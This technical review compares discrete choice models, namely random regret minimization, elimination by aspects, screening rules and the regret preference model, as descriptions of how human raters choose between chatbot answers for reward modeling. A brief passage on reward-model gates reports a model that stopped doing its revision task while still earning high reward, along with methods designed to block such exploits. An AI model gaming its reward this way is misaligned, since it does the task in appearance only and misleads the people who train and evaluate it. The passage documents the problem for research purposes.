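The second example cannot be repaired this way. It raises both weights to 3 and replaces k with a decoy d, which scores 1 for accuracy and 1.5 for brevity. Answer d is as accurate as i but less brief, so nobody has a reason to prefer it to i. The regrets are as follows.

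| Answer (accuracy, brevity) | Regret against i | Regret against j | Regret against d | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i (1, 2) | – | 3.10 | 0.89 | 3.99 | 62% |
| j (2, 1) | 3.10 | – | 1.75 | 4.85 | 26% |
| d (1, 1.5) | 2.39 | 3.25 | – | 5.64 | 12% |

Without d, i and j each have 50%. Adding the decoy d raises i to 62%, because d adds about twice as much regret to j as to i. It is briefer than j but doesn't beat i on anything. With the same weights, a linear logit would give i and j 45% each and d 10%.

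This violates regularity, so no random utility model with fixed values can produce these numbers. Hess and colleagues point out that if a population violates regularity, some of its members sometimes fail to maximize utility.

### What the curve contributes

Comparing options with one another is not enough to produce these effects. Chorus (2013), in *A Generalized Random Regret Minimization Model*, replaces the 1 inside the logarithm with a regret weight γ between 0 and 1:

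ln(γ + exp(β_m(x_jm − x_im)))

At γ = 1 this is the 2010 model. At γ = 0 the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the weighted gap. On a menu of J options, the sum of i's gaps is then the total of all the options' weighted attributes minus J times i's own. That total is the same for every option, so it drops out and leaves a linear logit with weights J times as large. A person could therefore compare every option with every other and still behave exactly like a utility maximizer, as long as being behind and being ahead counted equally.

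*New insights on random regret minimization models* (van Cranenburgh, Guevara and Chorus, 2015) identified another peculiarity of the 2010 model, which is that the weights control the bend of the curve as well as the importance of the attributes. When the weights or the gaps are small, people stay near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. In the decoy example, with the decoy on the menu, i gets 42% if the weights are 1, 51% if they are 2 and 62% if they are 3. Regularity holds when the weights are 1.

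Van Cranenburgh and colleagues separate the two roles with a scale parameter μ, so that each term becomes

μ ln(1 + exp((β_m/μ)(x_jm − x_im)))

As μ grows, the curve straightens and the model approaches the linear logit. Setting μ = 1 gives the 2010 model. As μ shrinks toward zero, the model approaches the original kinked function, summed over all rivals. In this limit, called pure random regret minimization, an option gets no credit for being ahead.

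### How well it fits

Most comparisons use the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to people's actual choices. It is negative, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. In his 2010 paper, Chorus fit the regret model and the linear logit to four datasets: choices between car and train trips, parking lots, shopping centers and paid travel information. The regret model fit better on the first three and the logit on the last.

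The differences in fit were tiny. On 1,000 choices of shopping center, the log-likelihood was −1,510 for regret and −1,514 for utility, or a typical probability of 22.1% rather than 22.0% for the center a person chose. Chorus held back about a third of each dataset to test predictions, and on this data the regret model did slightly better for three datasets and tied on parking. The models' estimates of what people cared about differed more. In the shopping data, grocery floor space mattered about twice as much, relative to the other attributes, under regret as under utility.

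Four years later, Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker (2014), in *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice modeling*, collected every comparison they could find in peer-reviewed journals and scholarly books. There were 43, from 21 publications. The regret model fit significantly better in 15, the utility model fit significantly better in 15, and the remaining 13 were statistical ties. Only eight comparisons included any test on held-out data:

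| Measure | Regret better | Utility better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data (43 comparisons) | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Average probability of held-out choices (7) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of held-out choices predicted correctly (7) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Again, nearly all the differences were small. Some comparisons even had one model winning on fit and the other on prediction.

Hybrid models, which apply the regret rule to some attributes and the linear rule to others, improved fit more often. They beat both parent models in about two-thirds of the cases where researchers tried them. In a 2013 paper, Chorus fitted his generalized model to 3,897 hypothetical route choices by Dutch commuters, letting γ differ by attribute. The commuters seemed to treat travel time and traffic deaths almost entirely linearly and travel costs almost entirely by the regret rule. But the gain in fit was too small to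 justify the extra parameters, and the plain utility model fit slightly better than the plain regret model (log-likelihoods of −2,847 and −2,851).

Chorus and colleagues suggest that the regret model fits better when a decision is difficult or important, or when people expect to have to defend it, because psychologists have found that people try harder to avoid regret in those conditions. The regret model tended to fit better for choices of cars, dating profiles and public policies (made by politicians), while the utility model tended to fit better for leisure activities and drivers' routes. In one study of car purchases, the regret model fit better for household members with a lot of responsibility for the decision, and the two models fit equally well for those with little. If the pattern is real, the regret model might fit better for raters who must justify each judgment in writing. But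 Chorus and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and they thought 43 comparisons were too few, and too concentrated in transport, for a formal statistical analysis.

Regret and utility models can fit the data almost equally well and still disagree about particular menus. In a study of company-car drivers choosing among alternative-fuel vehicles, the two models had nearly the same fit, but their predicted market shares differed by more than 5 percentage points in 26% of cases, and they predicted different winners in about 7% of the choice situations. In a study of commuters, the regret model predicted a 27% share for a compromise route, while the utility model predicted 23%.

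There are two reasons to discount this record. Only five of the 43 comparisons used choices people made in real life (revealed preferences), while the rest used hypothetical choices in surveys. Almost all the comparisons also set the regret model against a utility that is linear in the attributes, which is the easiest version to beat. Chorus and colleagues knew of only two papers that had tried a nonlinear utility, and they call such comparisons crucial. As the example above showed, a curved utility can reproduce the compromise effect, so a win over the linear logit may show only that something in the data is nonlinear.

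The record may also understate the model's performance. Chorus (2015), in *Random regret and moral decision making*, argues that the weights people reveal in surveys are usually small compared with the noise, so the 2010 model operates on the nearly straight part of its curve, where it can hardly differ from a linear logit. He reports a reanalysis of ten published datasets using the version with a scale parameter. On the four where the utility model had fit better, the estimated curve straightened out and the model reduced to the linear logit. On two others, the 2010 model was already about right. On the last four, the curve was more sharply bent than the 2010 model allows, and the fit improved greatly.

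On the shopping-center data, one of the examples, the linear logit had a log-likelihood of −2,305, the 2010 model −2,301, and the scale-adjusted model, which has one more parameter, −2,263. This gain is much larger than any in the 2010 paper. But the linear logit had no extra parameter to make its utilities nonlinear, so the test doesn't separate the effect of regret from that of curvature in general.

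Individual studies are just as divided. In health care, de Bekker-Grob and Chorus (2013) found only small differences in fit between utility, regret and hybrid models, although the models implied considerably different trade-offs. A later study, *Utility maximisation vs. regret minimization in health choice behaviour*, covers four more datasets, and utility had the higher log-likelihood on all of them:

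| Choices | Number of choices | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco products, hypothetical (US) | 24,372 | −39,413 | −39,420 |
| Tobacco products, actual use (US) | 2,031 | −2,202.1 | −2,202.5 |
| Genetic testing (Canada) | 18,240 | −21,457 | −21,488 |
| HIV prevention products (South Africa) | 3,658 | −4,612 | −4,629 |

A statistical test favored utility on three datasets and was inconclusive on actual tobacco use. The researchers then tried a model that let some people follow one rule and some the other, with two sets of tastes under each rule. They could estimate it only for the hypothetical tobacco choices and the HIV products, where it fit far better. It put 52% of people in the regret group for tobacco and 44% for HIV prevention.

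It is unclear how much of the mixture model's improvement comes from the decision rule. A model with several sets of tastes will usually beat a model with one, whatever rule people follow. The researchers report that their mixture also beats models with four sets of tastes and a single rule, but the test statistics they give for this comparison are almost identical to those for the simple models with a single set of tastes.

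Dennis, Ajewole and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Reactions to E. Coli and Antibiotic Residue Recalls*, asked 1,994 American meat eaters to choose among three places to buy ground beef, which differed in price, type of store, safety testing and recent recalls. The regret model fit better overall than the utility model, and a model that allowed for both rules classed about 60% of the consumers as regret minimizers. Talebi lists other studies in which regret did better, on hotel locations, park-and-ride lots and air-quality policies. He also cites a study of evacuation during the 2017 wildfires in Southern California in which neither model was clearly better, because the options varied too little.

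Differences between people may matter much more than the choice between regret and utility. Zhu, Gutiérrez-Vargas and Vandebroek (2023), in *Fitting mixed logit random regret minimization models using maximum simulated likelihood*, fitted the 2010 model to 1,060 route choices, ten from each of 106 people. When everyone had the same weights, the log-likelihood was −1,118. Letting the weight on travel time vary from person to person raised it to −771, which means the typical probability of the chosen route rose from about 35% to about 48%. Switching between regret and utility in the 2010 datasets never changed the fit by a comparable amount. A developer who wanted to predict raters' choices better would probably gain more from modeling differences between raters than from replacing utility with regret.

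Overall, random regret minimization describes choices among three or more options with a few clear attributes about as well as the linear logit does. This is a respectable result for a model that uses no extra parameters and predicts effects the logit rules out. But it outperforms other models in only a third of comparisons, by small margins and mostly against the simplest alternative, so these results don't show that people minimize regret.

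### Choosing none, and longer menus

Regret is relative, which causes trouble when people can decline every option, as when a rater finds none of four answers acceptable. In a utility model, the analyst can give "none" its own utility, and a rater picks it when even the best answer falls short. The regret model doesn't allow this interpretation, because regret depends on the gaps between answers. If every answer gains two points of accuracy, those gaps stay the same, and so do the regrets. As Chorus says, a menu of excellent options can generate as much regret as a menu of poor ones. "None" also has no accuracy or brevity to compare with that of the answers.

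Chorus dealt with this in 2010 by keeping only the choices in which people picked one of the three services. These made up 1,463 of the 1,836 choices in the travel-information survey.

Later work found that the wording of the opt-out option matters. In a 2014 paper, Stephane Hess, Matthew Beck and Chorus predicted that an option worded as a rejection of everything on offer would hurt the regret model. They expected an option worded as indifference to hurt the utility model more, because a person who finds all the options equally good has a reason to be indifferent but no reason to reject them. Two case studies supported both predictions. Chorus and colleagues mention an exception, a 2012 study in which the regret model fit better even with a "none of these" option, though its lead was much bigger without that option.

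This makes the health results above harder to interpret. In all three datasets where the utility model clearly did better, people could decline all the options, which may have favored that model. A test on raters would face the same problem, since a "both are bad" button could favor one model and an "about the same" button the other.

The length of the menu causes another problem, because each additional rival adds another set of terms to an option's regret. Van Cranenburgh, Prato and Chorus (2015), in *Accounting for variation in choice set size in Random Regret Minimization models*, demonstrate it with the pure version of the model and three options that score 0, 0.5 and 1 on a single attribute with a weight of 1. Their regrets are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the middle option is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to be chosen as the worst one. Now put a second copy of each option on the menu. Nothing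 about the options has changed, but the regrets double to 3, 1 and 0, and the odds rise to e², or about 7.4. (The paper gives 6.5, which comes from dividing rounded percentages.)

The model thus predicts that people choose more consistently as the menu gets longer. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and it makes the model fit badly when menus vary in length. They correct it by multiplying each regret by Γ/J, where J is the number of options and Γ is a constant. In the example with copies, this restores the original odds exactly.

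The correction has limits. In the 2010 model, changing Γ changes the bend of the curve, so an arbitrary constant affects the predictions. The scale-adjusted and pure versions avoid this. In the researchers' experience, the correction also works best with ten or more options, and raters rarely compare that many answers at once. For shorter menus, the researchers suggest estimating a separate correction for each length, which gave promising first results on one dataset. A developer whose data mixes three-way and five-way rankings would need something like this.

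### Finding attributes in text

The regret formula requires the same list of attributes for every option being compared. For train tickets, anyone can read the price and duration off the timetable. Chatbot answers don't come with such a list, so someone has to supply one before the formula can be applied.

One possible source is a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the interaction with blood pressure medicine". A person or a language model can grade each answer against every item. Alternatively, raters could score each answer on a few general scales, such as accuracy, completeness and tone, and then make their overall choice. Either method would produce a table much like the ones transport researchers use. Developers could then see from the fitted weights how much each quality matters to raters, whereas the usual Bradley-Terry reward model gives only a single number.

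However, the model can respond only to the attributes on the list. A neural network that reads the whole text can pick up a patronizing phrase or a clever example that nobody thought to list. Van Cranenburgh and Prato, in *On the robustness of random regret minimization modelling outcomes towards omitted attributes*, treat missing attributes as an ordinary risk and study how much they distort the results. Transport researchers can partly correct for them by adding a constant for each option. A constant for "train" can absorb whatever people like or dislike about trains on average. This works because the same train appears in many choices. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each answer appears only once, so researchers can't estimate a constant for it.

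Some attributes can also lack a fixed direction. People nearly always prefer a cheaper and faster trip, but they want long answers to some questions and short answers to others. A single weight on brevity would average over these cases. Pure random regret minimization is stricter because the analyst must know the sign of every weight before fitting the model, as Gutiérrez Vargas and colleagues note. Developers could replace brevity with an attribute such as "suitable length", where more is always better, but the grader would then have to judge what length is suitable, so grading would take over part of the preference modeling.

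The model's predictions can also depend on how finely the rubric divides qualities. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 2 and is split into two items, each with a weight of 1, that always receive identical scores. The split changes the predictions of the 2010 regret model but not those of a linear logit. With one item, falling a point behind raises regret about 2.5 times as much as moving a point ahead lowers it. With two items, the ratio is only 1.6, because each smaller weight keeps the comparison on a straighter part of the curve. Two teams that measure the same qualities with different rubrics could therefore reach different conclusions about how strongly raters avoid regret. The split doesn't affect the pure version, because its curve consists of two straight lines.

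The number of rubric items can also vary between prompts. Total regret grows with the number of attributes as well as the number of rivals, so a prompt with a 20-item rubric would seem to elicit more decisive choices than one with five items. A weighted sum has a similar defect. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues say their correction for menu length can also handle varying numbers of attributes.

If a person scores four answers side by side, the accuracy score for one may already depend on how accurate the others look. A regret model fitted to those scores would then count the comparison twice. Grading each answer separately would avoid this, but it would take more work and probably produce noisier scores.

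Developers could also let a network learn the attributes. It would output, say, eight numbers for each answer instead of one, and the regret formula would turn the differences between answers on each number into choice probabilities. This would restore the flexibility lost with a fixed rubric, although the eight numbers would no longer have names. The method would need menus of three or more answers, because on pairs the formula reduces to an ordinary logit on the weighted sum, and the data don't determine how that sum divides into attributes.

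Even a good fit wouldn't provide a reward in the usual sense, because an answer's regret depends on the other answers it is compared with. In his 2015 talk, Chorus describes random regret minimization as "a model of behavior, not of valuation", and says that linear utility is both. He was thinking of economists who want to know what a new road is worth to the people who use it. Developers are asking much the same question when they want to know how good an answer is, apart from the other answers a rater saw with it.

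## The case for non-compensatory choice rules

A rater who finds a dangerous error halfway through a long medical answer may stop reading and pick the other one. Nothing in the second half can then make up for the error, because the rater hasn't read it. Random regret minimization can't describe this behavior because, although it is only semi-compensatory, it adds up the shortfalls on every attribute. Non-compensatory rules can, because they treat a choice as a series of tests that each option passes or fails.

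### The rules as procedures

The set of lecture notes *Heuristic Choice Models* describes the lexicographic rule, under which a person picks the option that does best on the most important attribute and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. A rater who follows this rule and puts accuracy first prefers an answer that scores 9 for accuracy and 0 for brevity to one that scores 8 for accuracy and 10 for brevity.

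A conjunctive rule requires an option to reach a minimum on every attribute the person checks, while a disjunctive rule requires it to reach at least one of those minimums. Suppose a rater's minimums are 7 for accuracy and 5 for brevity. In the ibuprofen example, the long answer A (accuracy 9, brevity 3) and the short answer B (accuracy 6, brevity 8) each meet one minimum and miss the other, so both fail the conjunctive rule and pass the disjunctive one.

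The rater then needs a way to reach a single choice. *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) adds a second stage in which people compare the surviving options by random utility and never choose a rejected one. In *A non-compensatory model of transportation behavior based on sequential consideration of attributes* (Recker and Golob, 1979), travelers instead adjust their standards and repeat the elimination until one option remains.

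A cutoff can also be soft. In *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs* (Swait, 2001), missing a cutoff costs utility but doesn't rule the option out. For attributes with a minimum, a simple version is

V = Σ_m β_m x_m − Σ_m π_m max(0, c_m − x_m)

where c_m is the cutoff on attribute m and π_m is the penalty for each point below it. With the weights used earlier, A leads B by 10.5 to 10. An accuracy cutoff of 7 with a penalty of 3 lowers B to 7 and raises A's share from 62% to 97%. As the penalty grows, the soft cutoff turns into a conjunctive screen.

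Researchers usually find the cutoffs by asking people to state them. Truong, Adamowicz and Boxall (2015), in *Modeling non-compensatory preferences in environmental valuation*, warn that the answers may be inaccurate and that asking may bias people's choices. Their model instead estimates the cutoffs from the choices people make.

### Why a rater might screen

Screening saves effort. Bell, Lee and Russell, in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice*, suppose that people choose a screening rule much as they choose a product. A rule is worth

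λ × (number of options removed) − (expected utility lost)

where λ is the cost of thinking about one more option. They measure the expected utility of a menu by the logarithm of the sum of e^score over its options. With four answers scoring 2, 1, 0 and −1, a rule that removes the worst two loses only 0.13 of expected utility. It pays off whenever considering an answer costs more than about 0.06. Bell and his coauthors built the model for car buyers, but a rater with four long answers to read has a similar incentive.

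Screening can still produce good choices. *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* examines people whose true preferences are a weighted sum of yes-or-no attributes but who choose by eliminating options one attribute at a time, in a fixed order. This method works very well over a range of conditions, though a rule closer to counting attributes does better when preferences are strongly compensatory. Labels from raters who screen can therefore still reflect compensatory values.

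The instructions that raters receive may push them toward either compensatory or non-compensatory rules. The instructions in *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, tell annotators that "it's not necessary to check off all rules perfectly" and ask which answer best follows the guidelines, which is close to asking for a weighted sum. They also offer annotators a "Both bad" label for pairs in which neither answer is adequate, which encourages them to apply a minimum standard.

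Written critiques can suggest what raters find decisive. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human critique rejects one answer for historical inaccuracies. The model's critique favors the same winner, but for its structure, and describes both answers as factually correct. The paper also tests ways to check whether a model's critique is sound, using 49 labeled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45 right when it compared only the core points with those of the human critique. When it compared all the points, it got 42 right using the same measure and 46 using another. This is weak evidence that a few serious flaws decide most comparisons, and a rater who gave those flaws a large weight would write the same critiques.

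### Elimination by aspects

Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, is the best-known rule of this kind. An aspect is a property that an option either has or lacks, such as "warns about the interaction", and each aspect has a positive weight. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) describes the procedure. A person draws an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until one option remains or all the remaining options have the same aspects, in which case the person picks one of them at random.

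With two options, an aspect that both have eliminates neither, so the first unshared aspect the person draws settles the choice:

P(A over B) = (weight of aspects only A has) / (weight of aspects only A has + weight of aspects only B has)

Suppose answers A and B both warn about the drug interaction, an aspect worth 3. A also explains how the interaction works (1), and B also names a safer painkiller (2). Answer C has no warning but is short (2).

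| Pair | Unshared weight | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 against 2 | 1/3 |
| A over C | 4 against 2 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 5 against 2 | 5/7 |

Bradley-Terry requires the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to multiply to 1. Here the odds are 1/2, 5/2 and 1/2, which multiply to 5/8. From the results of A and B against C, the model predicts that B beats A 56% of the time, but B actually wins 67% of the time because the warning counts against C but cancels when A is compared with B. Pairwise comparisons can therefore reveal this rule if the same answers appear in several pairs.

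The deviation can be small. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts A over C and B over A at about 63% each instead of 67%, and B over C at 75% instead of 71%. The deviation becomes extreme when one option is a slightly improved copy of another. *Heuristic Choice Models* gives an example with trips to Paris and Rome, each worth 1,000, and a trip to Paris with an extra dollar. Paris plus a dollar beats plain Paris every time, since the dollar is the only aspect they don't share. Yet the dollar raises its chance against Rome only from 50% to 50.02%. Correcting a typo in an answer could have the same effect, and no Bradley-Terry scores can represent both a certain win over the original and almost no gain against other answers.

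Elimination by aspects does preserve the order of options. One option beats another more than half the time exactly when its unshared aspects weigh more. Adding the shared aspects to both sides doesn't change which is heavier, so the option with the greater total weight wins most of the time in every pair. Majority preferences therefore never cycle, a property that Rieskamp and colleagues call weak stochastic transitivity. In the example, the totals are 5 for B, 4 for A and 2 for C. No strength offsets a failure within a single decision, but over many decisions several light aspects can make up for a missing heavy one. If a reward model only has to rank answers, the total weight would work well as a score.

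Modelers don't have to list the aspects in advance. *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (2012) describes a 2006 method that inferred the number of aspects, their weights and which options had them from paired choices, and that outperformed previous models. But the method depends on repeated comparisons of the same objects, which reward-modeling datasets seldom contain.

### Non-compensatory does not mean non-utility

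Elimination by aspects produces the choice probabilities of a random utility model, so the choices of a person who eliminates options can still be consistent with utility maximization. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, call elimination by aspects a fundamentally different process from random utility maximization, which is fair as a description of how a person decides.

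To see this, imagine that the person draws the whole order of aspects before looking at the menu. With five aspects there are 120 possible orders, and the probability of the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is

(w_1 / (w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5)) × (w_2 / (w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5)) × (w_3 / (w_3 + w_4 + w_5)) × (w_4 / (w_4 + w_5))

where w_i is the weight of aspect i. Give an option 16 points if it has the first aspect in the order, 8 for the second, then 4, 2 and 1. Each aspect is worth more than all the later ones together, so the option with the most points is the one that survives elimination. Every order thus assigns each option a fixed utility, whatever else is on the menu, and chance enters only through the draw of the order (and through coin tosses between options with identical aspects).

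Elimination by aspects obeys regularity, though it can violate IIA. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* proves that the multinomial logit is a special case of it. If each answer has a single aspect of its own, with weight e^score, the first draw determines the choice, which gives the logit formula. Hess and his coauthors cite a proof by Batley and Daly that certain tree-shaped versions of elimination by aspects are exactly equivalent to nested-logit-type models, as long as every attribute is either present or absent.

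Random regret minimization, by contrast, is semi-compensatory but can violate regularity. Evidence that raters screen answers would therefore not be evidence against utility-based models.

### When a score can imitate screening

A weighted sum can act as a lexicographic rule if the weight on the first attribute is large enough. If accuracy and brevity are both scored from 0 to 10 in whole points, then 11 × accuracy + brevity always ranks the more accurate response higher, because 10 points of brevity can't outweigh one point of accuracy. If graders use tenths of a point, the weight on accuracy has to exceed 100, and with hundredths, 1,000.

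If accuracy and brevity can take any value in the range, no numerical score can rank answers by accuracy first and brevity second. At each level of accuracy, the briefest answer would need a higher score than the longest, leaving an interval between the two scores. The intervals for different levels couldn't overlap, because every answer at the higher level would have to outscore every answer at the lower one. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more levels of accuracy between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so the score can't exist.

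This limit matters little for text. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can write only finitely many answers, and any consistent ranking of a finite list can be turned into scores. In practice, the penalty for a dangerous error is hard to estimate. If raters never choose an answer with such an error over one without it, a larger gap between the two scores always fits the data better, so the penalty the reward model learns depends on when training stops as well as on how bad raters think the error is.

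Some non-compensatory rules produce no consistent ranking. In 1969 Tversky described the lexicographic semiorder, in which small differences on the most important attribute count as ties. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate answer if the two differ by more than one point, and otherwise picks the briefer one. The three answers are:

- A, with accuracy 9 and brevity 2
- B, with accuracy 8 and brevity 5
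- C, with accuracy 7 and brevity 8

B beats A on brevity, C beats B on brevity, and A beats C on accuracy. No score can reproduce this cycle, however steep its penalties. Without noise, the rule also violates the triangle condition, so Regenwetter's reanalysis suggests such cycles are uncommon, at least in the experiments it covered.

### Tests on shoppers

Gilbride and Allenby tested screening using a camera survey in which 302 people each made 14 choices, 12 for fitting the models and two for testing them. Each choice offered six cameras, described by eight attributes, and the option of buying none. Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute. According to Bell and his coauthors, the conjunctive rule fit better than the disjunctive one.

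*A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides* (Wamhoff and Baumgartner, 2021) reanalyzed the camera data and added two surveys of students. It compared conjunctive screening with a linear model without a screening stage.

| Product | People | Held-out choices predicted, linear | Held-out choices predicted, with screening | People who screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 302 | 44.2% | 45.6% | 72% |
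| Printers | 121 | 56.3% | 58.5% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 148 | 58.2% | 62.0% | 82% |

Screening improved prediction for all three products. The linear model already had separate weights for each person, so ordinary differences in taste can't easily explain the gain. The gain is small, however, at about eight choices out of 604 for cameras.

Estimates of how many people screen also vary between analyses of the same data. The share for cameras was 92% in the original study and 72% in the reanalysis. When Wamhoff and Baumgartner let people reject values at either extreme, their model implied that 67% of respondents ruled out cameras for being too cheap, presumably because they took a low price as a sign of poor quality. That version predicted 45.2% of the held-out choices, about the same as the one-sided rule, although the two give quite different accounts of how people screen.

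Surveys like these may understate screening. Wamhoff and Baumgartner point out that designers normally keep attributes within a range respondents find acceptable, so people rarely see a product they would reject outright. Raters, however, do see answers they might reject outright, such as ones that are simply wrong.

Elimination by aspects itself has a weaker record. In *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, Gilbride and Allenby compared it with a two-stage model in which people screen out some options and then weigh all the attributes of the rest. On data from a commercial survey, the two-stage model performed better than elimination by aspects and about as well as conjunctive screening.

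### Different rules or different tastes

People may not all follow the same rule. Hess and his coauthors fitted models in which one group maximizes utility and another follows a different rule, and estimated the size of each group from the data. The models assume that each person uses the same rule for every choice.

One study tested for lexicographic choice using a Danish survey that asked 1,676 drivers to choose eight times between two trips that differed only in time and cost. About 14% always took the cheaper trip and 6% always took the faster one. Adding separate groups for these drivers to the choice model raised the log-likelihood from −8,926 to −8,030. But a driver who always picks the cheaper trip may care a great deal about money and still be willing to pay for a faster trip if it saved enough time. A mixed logit, which allows for such differences in taste, reached −7,361 without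 any lexicographic groups. Adding the groups to the mixed logit gained only 10 more points, which is statistically significant but far smaller than the original gain of 896.

They tested elimination by aspects on 7,968 choices by 996 British rail travelers, each among three tickets that differed in travel time, fare, seat reservation, wifi and flexibility. The model couldn't be fitted alone because it gave some actual choices a probability of zero. They tried four ways of turning time and fare into pass-or-fail tests and mixed each with a logit. The best version, which eliminates everything except the fastest or cheapest ticket, raised the log-likelihood from −6,289 to −5,767. A mixed logit with no elimination did better, reaching −5,454 with one fewer parameter. When they let tastes vary, three of the four elimination groups disappeared and the fourth shrank by more than half.

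A third test mixed utility with an early version of random regret minimization, using 3,680 choices by British commuters. The table gives the estimated share of people who follow the alternative rule.

| Alternative rule | Share if utility maximizers have the same tastes | Share if their tastes vary |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic (cheapest or fastest) | 19% | 10% |
| Elimination by aspects (best version) | 29% | 12% |
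| Random regret minimization | 39% | 32% |

Much of the apparent difference in decision rules is therefore a difference in taste, especially for the two non-compensatory rules. Differences in rules can also look like differences in taste. In the Danish data, the estimated spread in how much drivers would pay to save an hour fell by more than half when lexicographic groups were added to the mixed logit, because extreme tastes were no longer needed to explain drivers who never traded time for money. Hess and his coauthors recommend allowing for differences in both rules and tastes in the same model. To do this with raters, a developer would need many comparisons from each rater and a record of who made each one.

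### Gates and vetoes in reward models

Several recent training methods use a non-compensatory rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) grades a response against a list of criteria, some of them essential. A weighted sum would let a response make up for failing an essential criterion by doing well on others, so the method sets the reward to zero if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two of them. *CARE* (2026) likewise sets the score to zero if a response violates any of its constraints against known exploits.

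A veto can also apply only to positive rewards. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a detected exploit cancels an image's positive preference reward but leaves a negative one unchanged. Avoiding the exploit adds no bonus, so the image model's reward doesn't increase if it optimizes for the detector beyond passing the test.

Some gates only approximate the rule they are meant to enforce. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) multiplies an agent's return by a factor that drops sharply once the agent breaks a moral rule, and also subtracts a penalty for each violation. In the strict version, an agent with no violations keeps 99.75% of its return, while an agent with one violation keeps 0.25% and then loses 10 points. A return of 100 is therefore worth 99.75 with no violations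 and −9.75 with one. However, a return of 100,000 with one violation would be worth about 240, so a large enough return can still outweigh a violation.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a gate that had no effect on training. Each step of a model's reasoning gets a weighted average of its scores on seven qualities, unless its score for logic or factuality falls below 0.5. In that case, it gets the lower of those two scores. The paper attributes the null result to combining all the scores into one number before training, and moves the constraint to the stage where the system selects an answer. The formula can also give a step that fails the gate a higher score than one that passes. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a step with 0.5 for logic and factuality and zero for everything else passes and gets 0.2, while a step with 0.49 for both fails and gets 0.49.

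Keeping the gate separate from the reward worked better in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), which discards whole groups of attempts when they fail a rubric. Without the gate, a model trained to revise paragraphs sometimes stopped revising them while still earning high rewards. Including the rubric in the reward didn't prevent this, and it lowered performance on both the revision task and a medical one.

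Designers added these rules to stop models from exploiting the reward, not to describe how raters choose. The ethical-agents paper states that its moral parameters are hand-chosen. Whether a gate improves training is a separate question from whether raters screen answers or weigh all their merits.

A test on human choices would need to record which qualities decided each comparison. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) collects that kind of record from a language model. For each pair of texts, the model lists the features on which they differ and marks which text is stronger on each. On 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered every feature the researchers had planted. With similar records from human raters, researchers could check how often an answer rated less accurate still wins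 the comparison, and whether it wins more often as its other advantages grow.

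## The case for regret as departure from the best available action

Reinforcement learning researchers often ask people to compare unfinished behavior, such as two short clips of a moving car, rather than finished products like a camera, a train ticket or a complete answer. Knox and colleagues describe a pair in which one car speeds toward a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other clip, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape and receives a small penalty. Someone who counted only the rewards inside the clips would prefer the first, where there is no penalty yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second, because its driver did the right thing.

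The regret preference model explains this choice by comparing each action with the best one available at that moment. This quantity differs from Chorus's attribute-level regret.

### Scoring a piece of behavior

A task consists of states (such as positions on a map), actions, and a reward for each step. A segment is a short run of states and actions from a longer episode. The standard model compares segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment.

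The regret preference model needs two more quantities. V*(s) is the total future reward that an agent can expect from state s if it always acts as well as possible. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The optimal advantage of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of these shortfalls, with the sign reversed:

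regret = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

The chance of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is then the logistic function of regret(2) − regret(1).

If every action has only one possible result, the formula becomes simpler. Q*(s_t, a_t) is then the reward for the step plus the value of the next state, so the regret of a two-step segment is

[V*(s_0) − r_0 − V*(s_1)] + [V*(s_1) − r_1 − V*(s_2)]

The value of the middle state cancels, as all intermediate values do in longer segments, which leaves

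regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Regret is therefore the amount by which the segment has lowered the best total still within reach.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose the agent starts five steps away, so that V*(start) is −5. Two steps toward the goal have a partial return of −2 and leave three to go, for a total of −5 and a regret of 0. Two steps away from the goal have the same partial return but leave seven to go, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4. The standard model predicts an even split because the partial returns are equal. The regret preference model predicts that 98% of the time people choose the segment that approaches the goal.

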